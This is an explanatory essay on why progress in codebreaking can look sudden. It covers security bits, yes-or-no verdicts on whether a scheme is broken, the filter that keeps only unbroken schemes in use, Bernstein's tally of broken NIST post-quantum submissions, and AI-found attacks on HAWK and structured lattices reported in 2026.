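# Selection effects that make progress in codebreaking look discontinuous

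## What it means for a cipher to be broken, and the argument about sudden breaks

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat those methods. Web browsers, banks and phone networks rely on a fairly small set of cryptographic methods, and they keep using each one as long as nobody knows how to defeat it. When somebody finds a way, the break can look very abrupt. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept a method called SIKE in its competition for new standards. A few weeks later, as the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recounts in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), researchers published an attack that broke one version of it in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

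Events like these make cryptanalysis seem to advance in leaps. That impression may come partly from a selection effect, a distortion caused by how cases come to people's attention. Users see only methods that have survived every attack so far, and they hear about cryptanalysis mostly when one of those methods is broken. How much of the apparent suddenness this explains depends on what "broken" means and how methods come into use.

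### Schemes, attacks and costs in bits

A scheme is a fully specified cryptographic method. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. A key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to, and a digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular private key. Designers normally publish everything about a scheme except the keys. An attack is a procedure that defeats the scheme's purpose without the key, for example by reading a message, forging a signature or working out the key.

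Any scheme with a short, reusable key can be attacked by trying every key, so the useful question is how much work the best known attack needs. Cryptographers write this amount as a power of two. By the convention in NIST's glossary entry for *security strength*, a scheme has S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations.

A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try all 2^40 possible values of a 40-bit key, about 1.1 trillion, in some 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe, to try all 2^128 values of a 128-bit key. The second key is only about three times as long as the first, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys to search, so the 88 extra bits multiply it by about 3 × 10^26. For the same reason, an attack that cuts the work of breaking a scheme by 20 bits reduces it by a factor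 of about a million.

An attack that needs little computation may hardly ever work, so Bernstein follows the usual practice of dividing the computation by the chance of success. One attack on LEDAcrypt, an encryption scheme submitted to NIST, takes only as much computation as 2^49.2 encryptions with a standard cipher, but it recovers just one key in 2^47.7. The ratio is about 2^97, or 97 bits of security, which is still far below the 256 bits the designers claimed for that version.

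A scheme counts as broken if an attack on it takes less computation than its security target. In the competition that SIKE entered, NIST set the minimum target at the computation needed to search all the keys of AES-128, the 128-bit version of the most widely used cipher. NIST estimated that this search would take 2^143 "gates", the elementary steps of a computer circuit. The figure exceeds 2^128 because testing each key takes around 2^15 gates on these numbers. Such figures depend heavily on the unit. In 2016, NIST described the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same 256-bit fingerprint first as 128 bits and later that year as 2^146 gates.

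A break is a known attack that takes less work than the target. It need not be practical. If somebody showed how to find an AES-128 key with a hundredth of the work of a full search, AES-128 would count as broken, even though no one could carry out the attack. A demonstrated break is one that researchers have run on a computer. A partial attack either reduces the work required, but not below the target, or succeeds only against a weakened version of the scheme.

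Two results from July 2026 show the difference. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that the company's AI model found on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened AES. For a small version of HAWK, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the attack ran in a few hours against a deliberately weak instance that HAWK's designers had set as a challenge, and that it roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. The attack remains impractical at larger key sizes, but Anthropic reports that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to keep the same level of security. HAWK as submitted therefore counts as broken when measured against the security its designers claimed for each key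 size.

The AES result is a partial attack. AES-128 scrambles its input by repeating one basic step, called a round, ten times. Cryptanalysts measure their progress on reduced-round versions, and the new attack reaches seven rounds. It takes 2^89 operations, about 20 billion years on the billion-a-second machine, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. The attack leaves the full ten-round cipher as safe as it was before, and Green calls it a small increment in knowledge.

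### How a scheme comes into use

Some schemes come from companies or industry standards bodies, but the open competitions that NIST runs are the best-known model. NIST (2016) describes the procedure. NIST first discusses in public what a new standard should do, then publishes the submission rules and selection criteria. Researchers anywhere in the world may submit designs and publish attacks on them. Attracting these attacks is the main purpose of a competition, since it focuses cryptanalysts on a short list of designs. After each round, NIST drops some candidates and publishes its reasons. About five usually reach the last round.

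NIST then picks a winner and drafts a standard, and the public has at least 90 days to comment before the Secretary of Commerce approves it. The standard binds US federal agencies outside national security, and banks, software companies and other governments adopt it by choice. NIST reviews each standard at least every five years and may renew, revise or withdraw it, at once or in stages.

NIST is running a competition for signature schemes that will withstand quantum computers and that do not all rest on one family of mathematics. Its 2022 call drew 40 candidates, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). NIST advanced 14 of them to a second round. In May 2026, after 18 more months of evaluation, it kept nine and expected the next phase to last about two years, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round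 of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK was one of the nine, and Anthropic published its attack on HAWK about eleven weeks later.

The deployment filter is the practice of selecting and using only schemes with no known break. Competitions apply it most visibly, but engineers also apply it whenever they drop a scheme after reading about an attack.

### Measuring a discontinuity

"Discontinuous" is a loose word, and the most usable definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that went through 38 historical trends in technology looking for sudden jumps. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which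 amounts to this:

size in years = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years elapsed

Suppose the best attack on a hypothetical cipher required 120 bits of work in 2000 and 110 bits in 2010, a rate of progress of one bit a year. In 2015 somebody publishes an attack that requires 70 bits. That is 40 bits of progress, or 40 years' worth at the earlier rate, in five years, so the discontinuity is 35 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

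If the 2015 attack had had a complexity of 105 bits, the discontinuity would be zero. A five-bit improvement in one paper after five years without any only brings the cipher back to its trend, though it may feel like a jump.

The answer depends heavily on the measure. If we count raw operations instead of bits, the fall from 2^110 to 2^70 equals about three and a half days of progress at the earlier rate, because the decade before it had already removed more than 99.9% of the original 2^120 operations. Cryptographers have good reason to think in bits, and bits are the natural choice here. The calculation also requires earlier data points. AI Impacts does not score a data point with fewer than two before it, and a scheme that is broken completely by its first published attack has no earlier rate to compare with.

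AI Impacts also labels a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data were sparse or erratic, a point far off the trend line should not have been very surprising, however many years the discontinuity is calculated to be.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument that selection exaggerates the jumps goes as follows.

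1. People use a scheme only while they know of no attack that breaks it.
2. They give each scheme a yes-or-no verdict: it is broken or it is not.
3. So any structural weakness in a scheme that people use comes to light as a jump, from "unbroken" to "broken".
4. Other trends in capability do not pass through a filter of this kind.
5. So the record of broken schemes makes progress in cryptanalysis look more discontinuous than it is.

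Premise 1 is the deployment filter, which means that a scheme that is visibly weak from the start is not deployed and so cannot fail in use. Bernstein points out that any selection process that skips publicly broken schemes will seem to have a perfect success rate at the moment of selection, even if some of its choices are breakable. Its failures can only appear afterwards.

Premise 2 concerns how people record progress. Attack cost reflects partial progress, but the verdict on whether a cipher is broken does not. Bernstein's own tally of NIST submissions lists a scheme that misses the target by an estimated 7 bits under the same heading as schemes whose keys can be recovered in seconds. Conversely, the cost of the best attack could fall towards the target for years without changing the verdict.

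Step 3 is meant to follow from those two. "Structural" here describes a weakness in the mathematics of the scheme, as opposed to a programmer's mistake in one piece of software or a key that is too short. People can roughly predict when a short key will fail, because they can track how fast computers are improving and estimate when a search will become feasible. A structural weakness is present from the time the scheme is designed, but there is no similar way to predict when someone will discover it.

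Premise 4 supplies the comparison needed to show that breaks look more sudden than advances elsewhere, rather than merely sudden. For example, in the chess program ratings that AI Impacts also examined, a program is listed with whatever rating it earns, and the next year's best program gets a slightly different one. A program doesn't have to seem unbeatable to be listed, and it isn't removed after its first defeat. The premise allows for some selection in those other records. AI Impacts introduced a different kind by deliberately looking for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

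The conclusion in step 5 is that progress looks more sudden in the dated list of verdicts than it is in cryptanalysts' actual ability, which nobody observes directly. This is compatible with that ability growing either smoothly or in bursts.

### How often, how large, how surprising

Someone who calls progress in codebreaking discontinuous may have any of three claims in mind.

The claim may be that jumps happen often. Checking this requires counting the jumps and dividing by something, and the result depends on the divisor. The rate of breaks per year among the 69 schemes that entered NIST's earlier competition will differ from the rate among the handful that secure most web traffic.

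A claim that a break was sudden may be about the size of the loss in security, which one can state in bits or, if there is a record of earlier progress, in years of progress at the earlier rate. The small version of HAWK, for example, lost 26 bits at once. Calling a scheme "broken" doesn't show how large the loss was.

Calling a break sudden may also be a claim about surprise, meaning how far the event was from what the scheme's users had reason to expect. Surprise depends on what people were watching. Imagine a hundred schemes in use, one of which is broken every year. An insurer who covers all hundred sees a steady loss of 1% a year and can price it. For the users of the scheme broken this year, which had a clean record until then, the break is an unexpected catastrophe. A jump can also be large without surprising many people, if the scheme was young and specialists had never trusted it.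 AI Impacts' "robust" label exists for much the same reason, since a jump can equal many years of progress at the earlier rate without being a real shock.

The events of December 2026 show how much the three can differ. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies named no schemes and published no attack costs, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noted that the agency's list of algorithms to look out for included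 some widely used schemes built on 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older rival. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", though nobody has confirmed this.

Engineers were plainly very surprised. Valsorda began planning to drop those curves from key exchange as soon as possible, and both AI companies moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. The size of the advance is unknown outside a small group, because nobody has published figures comparing the resources an attack needed before and after it. A single announcement also gives very little evidence of how often such advances happen.

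## How a yes-or-no verdict turns gradual progress into a sudden break

Under Premise 2, people record a scheme as either broken or unbroken and leave out how much computation the attack takes. Suppose the best known attack on some scheme takes 2^163 gates, and every year somebody publishes a slightly better one that lowers the exponent by two, dividing the gate count by four. The security target is 2^143 gates, the number needed for an AES-128 key search.

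After ten years the attack costs 2^143 gates, the same as the key search, so the scheme still counts as unbroken. The eleventh improvement lowers the cost to 2^141, which breaks the scheme. This improvement is the same size as the first, and its discontinuity is zero by AI Impacts' formula. We can't apply the formula to the verdicts instead, because the earlier rate of progress would be zero and we would have to divide by it.

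Someone who tracked the attack complexity could have predicted the year of the break well in advance, while someone who saw only the verdict had no warning. In year 5 the complexity was 2^153, ten bits above the threshold for a break, and it was falling by two bits a year, which put the break in year 10. Cryptanalysts do record this kind of progress for some ciphers, such as the complexity of attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES, but most users never look at it. The same effect occurs outside codebreaking. For example, a list of Atlantic crossings showed no progress in aircraft until one could fly the whole way.

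### Which line counts

The example used one threshold for calling a scheme broken, the computation needed for an AES-128 key search. People also call a scheme broken when a government could afford the attack, or when a researcher has run it on a laptop, and these events can be decades apart.

We can estimate them roughly using the machine from earlier, which tests a billion AES keys a second. At 2^15 gates a key, it evaluates about 2^45 gates a second, or 2^62 in a 53-hour long weekend. Suppose that a determined state could run a billion such machines for a year, or about 2^100 gates, and that computers never get faster. The same steady decline then produces three different dates.

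| Year | Attack cost in gates | Cheaper than AES-128 key search? | Feasible for a state? | Feasible on one machine in a weekend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^163 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 2^143 | no (level) | no | no |
| 11 | 2^141 | yes | no | no |
| 32 | 2^99 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 | 2^61 | yes | yes | yes |

Cryptographers would call the event in year 11 a theoretical break and those in years 32 and 51 practical breaks. The first and last are forty years apart, and each looks sudden to someone who watches only that threshold. Faster computers would bring the two later dates forward but not the first, which depends on a comparison between two amounts of work, so the machine's speed cancels out.

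Real breaks differ widely in how much computation they take. Of the 69 submissions to NIST's earlier competition, Bernstein lists 33 as broken. He puts the cost of attacking LOCKER at 2^93 and RQC at 2^77. Both are well below the AES-128 target, but neither attack could be carried out on a laptop. An attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme, recovered the secret key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. Researchers forged signatures for another scheme, WalnutDSA, in under a second. By the estimates Bernstein collects, ten of the 33 attacks take at least 2^64 operations. If he had set his threshold at 2^64 instead of AES-128, he would have counted 23 broken schemes.

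For some schemes, the cost of an attack depends on how much data the attacker has. One attack on Picnic, a signature scheme, takes 2^86 operations with 2^35 signatures made with the same key, but only 2^64 operations with 2^57 signatures. NIST had said it would consider attacks that use up to 2^64 signatures, so the second figure counts under its rules. In practice, hardly any key will ever sign 2^57 (about 144 quadrillion) messages.

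### When nobody can tell which side of the line a scheme is on

So far we have treated the resources an attack needs as known. For one of the most important schemes now in use, they aren't known precisely enough to give a yes-or-no verdict.

Kyber, which NIST has standardized as ML-KEM, is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Breaking it comes down to finding unusually short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. The AES-128 target applies to the smallest version, Kyber-512.

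Kyber's designers estimated that an attack on Kyber-512 would take 2^151 gates, eight bits more than the target of 2^143. They added that better analysis and foreseeable improvements could lower the estimate by as much as 16 bits or raise it by as much as 14. That gives a range from 2^135 to 2^165, which spans a factor of about a billion and includes the target.

Much of the difficulty is deciding what to count. The standard lattice attack, called sieving, keeps an enormous list of grid steps and repeatedly combines them to make shorter ones, so it must constantly read from a huge memory. A key search needs almost no memory. Sieving seems to take fairly little work if we count reading a distant memory cell as a single gate, but far more if we count the work of moving data across a memory of that size. The total for a key search barely changes. NIST never defined its "gates", and Bernstein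 points out that the choice of definition can reverse which attack takes more work. The verdict can therefore change without anyone learning anything new about lattices.

In late 2022 NIST began to count memory access when it discussed the security of Kyber-512, and said this added "something like 20 to 40 bits of security". Bernstein reads "something like" generously, as 15 to 45 bits, and gets a range from 2^150 to 2^210, all above the target. He objects that NIST did not define the new method clearly and treated every bit operation as if it required a memory access. NIST also took an attack optimized without counting memory access and then added memory access to the total. A real attacker would presumably redesign the attack to use less memory.

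Bernstein notes advances in lattice attacks in every year from 2018 to 2023. One simple improvement, which Kyber's designers had not foreseen, removes almost ten bits from the gate count. Subtracting those bits from the designers' central estimate of 2^151 would leave a gate count just below 2^143. So by one way of counting, Kyber-512 may have gone from narrowly unbroken to narrowly broken at some point in those years, though no one can say when, or show that it did. By the other, it was never close to being broken.

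Bernstein's rule for such cases is to list a scheme as unbroken unless it is clearly broken. This is sensible for counting known failures, and he warns that the true number could be much higher, but it also makes the eventual break look bigger. If every estimate of the work needed to attack the made-up scheme could be wrong by 15 bits in either direction, the scheme counts as broken only when even the highest plausible figure is below 2^143, which happens in year 18 instead of year 11. By then the central estimate is 2^127. Users hear nothing for 17 years and then learn that an attack on their scheme probably takes about a 65,000th of the work the target requires.

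Under a rule like this, a scheme may be called broken without a better attack, because a paper that only narrows the range of uncertainty can push its upper end below the target. For EMBLEM, the scheme that misses the target by 7 bits, Bernstein scaled the Kyber-512 range down to EMBLEM's size and got 2^96 to 2^136. He called the scheme broken because even the top figure was too low, but he concedes that a more careful calculation might reverse the result.

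### A large advance that changed no verdict

A yes-or-no verdict can also stay the same when an attack improves greatly. In a modest example from October 2025, researchers improved a quantum version of sieving that combines three grid steps at a time. *Quantum Sieving Breakthrough* (2025) reports that the attack's running time in d dimensions fell from about 2^(0.3098d) to 2^(0.2846d). In 1,000 dimensions that saves 25 bits, a factor of more than 30 million, but NIST's lattice standards kept their status.

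A much larger case came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its AI model Claude had found for problems on structured lattices.

Many lattice schemes rely on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. The attacker has to find the unknowns in a large set of linear equations after a small random error has been added to each answer. In the plain version, all the coefficients are random, so the keys are very large. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE save space by building the coefficients from blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern. The size of each block is its degree, n, and the number of blocks is roughly the rank, k. ML-KEM-512, the standardized form of Kyber-512, uses two blocks of degree 256. ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice standard for signatures, also uses blocks of degree 256.

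Cryptographers had long wondered whether the repeating pattern would help an attacker. The best practical attacks ignore it, as the cryptographer Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, and treat a structured lattice as if it were a random one. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time, leaving out smaller factors, is

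n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is n^O(log n), a rate of growth that mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. It is slightly faster than any fixed power of n and very much slower than an exponential such as 2^n. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 expert members according to KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026), a German news article. Anthropic had given several of them the results two weeks before publication.

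A made-up example shows how much the rate of growth matters. Suppose one attack takes 2^(n/4) operations and another takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 256, both take 2^64 operations. At n = 512, the first takes 2^128 and the second 2^81, and at n = 1,024, the first takes 2^256 and the second 2^100. A designer who relied on doubling n to stay ahead of attackers would gain far less than expected against the second attack.

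Suppose the second attack's exponent is 20 times larger, a constant factor that the notation O(log n) leaves out. At n = 256 the attack then takes 2^1280 steps, compared with 2^64 for the first. Because its running time still grows more slowly, it becomes the faster attack once n passes about 15,500.

The real algorithm is in a similar position. CIRG's members used AI models to optimize the attack and to estimate how many operations it would need against the smallest standard versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. They found that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few, even under assumptions that favor the attacker. The older attacks on Kyber-512 take about 2^151 gates, so the new one would have to improve by more than 800 bits to match them. At two bits a year, that would take over four centuries. Each quantum operation also takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

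The speed-up appears as n grows, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises the rank. Because the rank is in the exponent of the running time, this makes the new attack even slower. CIRG advises organizations to keep moving to the standards and to choose the highest security level they can manage.

### Broken in theory, for large enough sizes

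The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, nevertheless concluded that nobody could go on treating Ring-LWE and Module-LWE as hard for quantum computers. In the same post, written a few hours before the paper came out, he said there was no imminent danger to anyone's encryption. The two statements are compatible because the first uses "broken" in an asymptotic sense, which concerns how fast the computation needed for an attack grows as the scheme gets larger, not how much is needed at the sizes people use.

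Aaronson was more cautious in a later note, which Michael Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Once the paper was public, Aaronson could see how steeply the required computation rises with the rank, and he wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can make that rise less steep.

RSA has been broken in the asymptotic sense for more than thirty years. Its security depends on factoring being hard, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers in polynomial time, which is faster than quasi-polynomial time. People kept using RSA because nobody had a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm on real keys. CIRG says that delaying the switch to lattices would be a mistake, because the new lattice attack needs a far larger quantum computer than breaking the older systems does.

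Theorists also sort algorithms by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the running time is subexponential, and an advance that barely passes can sound as dramatic as one that goes far beyond the threshold. In September 2026, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from \(n+o(n)\) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave an algorithm for plain LWE, the version without repeating patterns, whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential. The exponent in the running time is proportional to n divided by ln ln n, the logarithm of the logarithm of n. That divisor is about 1.8 when n is 512 and only 2.6 when n is a million, so the growth is subexponential but still very close to exponential. The result also covers only certain combinations of error size and modulus, and Hu notes that it does not directly apply to ML-KEM. CIRG mentions another set of slightly subexponential attacks, on structured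 lattices and for ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take. Anthropic's algorithm reduces exponential growth almost to polynomial growth, though only on a quantum computer and at fixed rank.

None of this changed the official verdict. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Asked whether the attack breaks them, Ryan answers "Not yet", and adds that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. Reuters, in a passage that Tsai quotes, reported that the algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in two of the standards. Confidence can fall by degrees without changing the verdict, as it did here. In the same batch of results, Anthropic reported no better attack on plain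 lattices, and some of its theorems strengthened the case for their security. The list of broken schemes shows neither the lower confidence in the two standards nor the stronger case for plain lattices.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and Aaronson remarks that large constants very often come down. No improved version seems to have appeared in the first few days after publication. It is an open question whether one would ever matter at n = 256, since the attack's complexity could fall by hundreds of bits and still leave it useless.

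Whether the November result counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on what we plot. It doesn't appear on a graph of the computation needed for the best known attack on ML-KEM-512, because older attacks still need far less. But if we plot how fast the computation needed for a quantum attack grows with n, it is probably the biggest advance since people began to build encryption on these lattices.

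### How much of a break the threshold can explain

A threshold affects when a break appears in the record and can make an ordinary year look exceptional, but it doesn't change how much work an attack takes. In the made-up example, the improvement that changed the verdict reduced that work by two bits. When uncertainty delayed the verdict, users heard about a 16-bit shortfall in year 18, but it had built up through improvements that were already published.

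A simple check on any break is to look up how much computation the best attack required just before it. If that amount was already close to the target, as it may be for Kyber-512, the threshold could account for most of the apparent suddenness. If it was far above the target, or if the new attack requires far less than the target, the threshold explains very little.

The three lines in the table give a rougher version of the same check for cases with no good cost estimates. A scheme whose attack cost falls by two bits a year crosses them one at a time, over forty years. SIKE crossed all three at once when an attack broke it in ten minutes. Recording verdicts instead of costs cannot produce a fall like that. Replacing the verdicts with costs would not always make the record smoother, either. For instance, the 26-bit fall in the cost of attacking the small version of HAWK would appear as a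 jump in a record of costs, wherever its designers had set the target.

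## Using only schemes with no known attack

The yes-or-no verdict can't account for a break as severe as SIKE's, but Premise 1, the deployment filter, may help explain why so few people expected it. When NIST kept SIKE in its competition in July 2022, none of the remaining schemes had a known break. This would have been true even if half of them were unsound.

Only schemes with no publicly known break are selected for deployment. The known failure rate, the share of selected schemes that somebody has publicly broken, is therefore zero at the moment of selection. This holds whatever the true failure rate, which is the share that can be broken at all, including by attacks nobody has found yet.

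Bernstein points out that this bias should fade with time, unlike survivorship bias, which comes from cases that have dropped out of the data. A table of the ten-year returns of today's investment funds leaves out the funds that closed after doing badly, and waiting another ten years won't bring them back. A list of newly selected schemes still includes the breakable ones. They are wrongly classified as secure, and cryptanalysts correct the classifications as they find attacks.

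The effect fades only if the list of schemes stays fixed. The known failure rate of the schemes that NIST picked in 2019 climbs over time. For the schemes that banks and browsers use today, it stays near zero indefinitely, because engineers replace each broken scheme with an unbroken one. A list of schemes in current use therefore suffers from survivorship bias, and it is the list most people rely on.

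### What a clean record is worth

A made-up example shows how many schemes with no known attack can still be flawed. Suppose designers publish 100 schemes, and half of them have a flaw that would allow a break. Cryptanalysts find each flaw at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the chance that a flaw stays hidden for t years is e^(−0.5t). A two-year review rejects every scheme with a known flaw.

The chance that a flaw survives the review is e^(−1), or about 37%. Roughly 18 of the 50 flawed schemes pass, along with all 50 sound ones. The flawed share of those that pass is

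0.5e^(−1) / (0.5e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ 27%

Nobody knows of a flaw in any of these 68 schemes. If cryptanalysts keep working at the same rate, the known failure rate among them then rises like this:

| Years since selection | Schemes broken so far | Known failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 27% |
| 1 | 7 | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 12 | 17% | 27% |
| 5 | 17 | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 18 | 27% | 27% |

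Lengthening the review to four years would reduce the share of flawed schemes to 12%, but getting it below 1% would take a little over nine years.

The example assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, which real ones surely aren't. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are found at a rate of 0.9 a year and the other half at 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.5. After the two-year review, 33% of the schemes that pass are flawed, and about five in six of their flaws are the harder kind to find. Review removes most of the easy flaws, so those that remain tend to be found late, when people already rely on the scheme.

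### Six years of NIST's first post-quantum competition

Bernstein measured the effect on real schemes. He took all 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its first competition for schemes that resist quantum computers, and checked which ones cryptanalysts had broken by November 2023. He used a well-known pool and only selections that people had actually made from it. This kept him from picking a group because it gave a striking result.

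His rule for "broken" gives unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, and it is narrow in other ways. He judged the original 2017 version of each submission, at its smallest proposed key size excluding toy versions, against the protection its designers had claimed. Software bugs don't count, and neither do attacks on later revisions, so he lists the signature scheme qTESLA as unbroken even though researchers broke a 2019 version of it. He also did not count a fast first-round attack on the encryption scheme LEDAkem that worked by submitting doctored messages for decryption, because the designers had never claimed to withstand such attacks. He listed LEDAkem as broken later, when a different attack defeated the protection they had claimed.

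| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Cryptanalysts broke 21 submissions during the first round, which ended in January 2019. (One passage of the paper gives 20, but the tables and totals give 21.) NIST's list for round 2 had 26 names. Some were mergers, which Bernstein traced back to the original submissions. He left out two because they were effectively new designs. Before NIST made its choice, they had been changed to avoid attacks on their predecessors.

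In January 2019 the known failure rate among the 48 survivors was zero, and less than five years later it was 25%. That is close to the 27% in the made-up example only by coincidence, because the example's numbers are not estimates.

Bernstein compares these results with three optimistic guesses: that at least 90% of new submissions would be secure, at least 90% of those that survived a round of public review, and at least 90% of those NIST selected. The results contradict all three. If each of NIST's 28 choices had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more failures would be about one in 4,000. At the same rate, the chance of 12 or more failures among 48 would be about one in 450. The true failure rates are at least as high as the known ones.

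The first-round figure is close to an earlier estimate. Bernstein had used the 15 submissions to the AES competition to estimate that about one in three new schemes is publicly broken within 12 months. In the post-quantum competition, 21 of 69 submissions (30%) were publicly broken in roughly a year.

The 21 early breaks and the 12 later ones are not enough to estimate how many flaws are still hidden. A single discovery rate of about 0.9 a year would fit both numbers, and it would imply that cryptanalysts had found practically every flaw in the pool by November 2023. But a mixture of easy and very hard flaws would fit just as well and could leave many undiscovered. Bernstein criticizes a model by Daniel Brown on similar grounds. In that model every scheme is breakable and has its own discovery rate, so any break confirms the model, and any scheme still unbroken can be explained as needing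 more time.

### Did NIST choose worse than chance?

Oddly, NIST's choices have fared worse than the group it chose from. NIST had kept ten of the 12 schemes that had no known attack at the time but were later broken.

Bernstein compares this with the picks of a blindfolded chimpanzee. If it chose 28 of the 48 schemes at random, it would pick seven of the 12 bad ones on average. Bernstein then assumes that every scheme fails independently with the same probability and calculates the chance that at least ten of the 28 fail and at most 12 of all 48 fail. That chance is below 0.75% whatever the probability of failure.

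That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it is the chance of getting both many failures among the chosen schemes and few overall. Given the 12 failures, a random draw of 28 schemes would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

The breaks weren't independent either, as Bernstein warns. Four of NIST's choices (LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC) use the same kind of mathematics, and a single paper broke all four. One attack also broke both LEDAkem and LEDApkc, which had merged into one submission. If we count each of these clusters as one scheme, six of the 24 schemes NIST chose were broken, compared with two of the 20 it rejected. A random draw would do at least that badly about 19% of the time. The two breaks among the rejected schemes also came from one paper, and if we merge them too, the figure is 9%. So the data don't establish that NIST did worse than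 chance, but they also give no sign that it did better, which is the bigger problem for anyone who treats selection by an expert body as evidence of security.

If the difference is real, speed might explain it. Bernstein hypothesizes that NIST in practice gave more weight to speed than to security, and that faster schemes tend to be less secure. He proposes testing both hypotheses and doesn't claim to have shown either. Outsiders can't easily check the first, because NIST published little about how it weighed the candidates. It called two of the unbroken schemes it dropped "too inefficient" and left 17 other rejections unexplained. Bernstein also suggests that selection itself might draw more attackers to a scheme.

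NIST's later competition for signature schemes offers some evidence on speed. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists NIST's criteria in order of importance, with security first and performance second. The entry rules still favoured speed and small size. A new lattice scheme had to offer at least one large performance advantage over both lattice signature schemes NIST had already chosen. NIST kept HAWK "because of its strong performance" while noting that its security arguments used less-studied elements. It also kept SNOVA after two rounds of attacks, partly because some versions with very small public keys had survived.

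Small and fast schemes might be weaker because designers often shrink keys by adding mathematical structure, which attackers can sometimes exploit. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reviewed the candidates in June 2026 and compared a signature scheme called UOV with its more compact relatives. UOV dates from 1999 and has huge public keys. Several variants that added structure to shrink the keys, including Rainbow, were badly broken, while UOV itself has a much better record. But Cloudflare knew of no attack on the extra structure in MAYO, a current variant. Another current variant, QR-UOV, is the only candidate in the family that has not had to change its original key sizes in response to new attacks.

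NIST's choices in May 2026 are mixed evidence for the speed hypothesis. According to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026), NIST dropped CROSS because a modest gain in performance didn't justify relying on a less mature problem. The speed hypothesis predicts the opposite. But NIST kept SNOVA, even though *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026) had announced an attack in February that lowered the security of eight of SNOVA's 11 proposed versions.

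### The newer signature competition

Nobody seems to have repeated Bernstein's count for the signature competition, but what happened to its candidates shows the same selection effect. NIST rejected ten of the 50 submissions before the first round. According to Alagic and colleagues, it checked only that each package was complete, with working code, a written specification and the necessary legal statements. Known attacks did not affect acceptance, so NIST began filtering out schemes with known attacks only after it had accepted the candidates.

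NIST dropped five candidates in May 2026, partly because of attacks. Project Eleven mentions that one attack had cut the security of LESS by 12 to 24 bits and that another had forced CROSS to change its parameters. NIST rejected the other three, Mirath, PERK and RYDE, mainly because they faced strong competition from similar designs. The filter is therefore sometimes stricter than Premise 1 suggests, since NIST rejects schemes that nobody has broken. It can also be looser, as when NIST kept SNOVA because its designers could replace the weakened versions with others.

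NIST knew of no break in any of the nine remaining schemes, including HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed Anthropic's attack and withdrew the scheme the day after it was published. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now marks HAWK as withdrawn.

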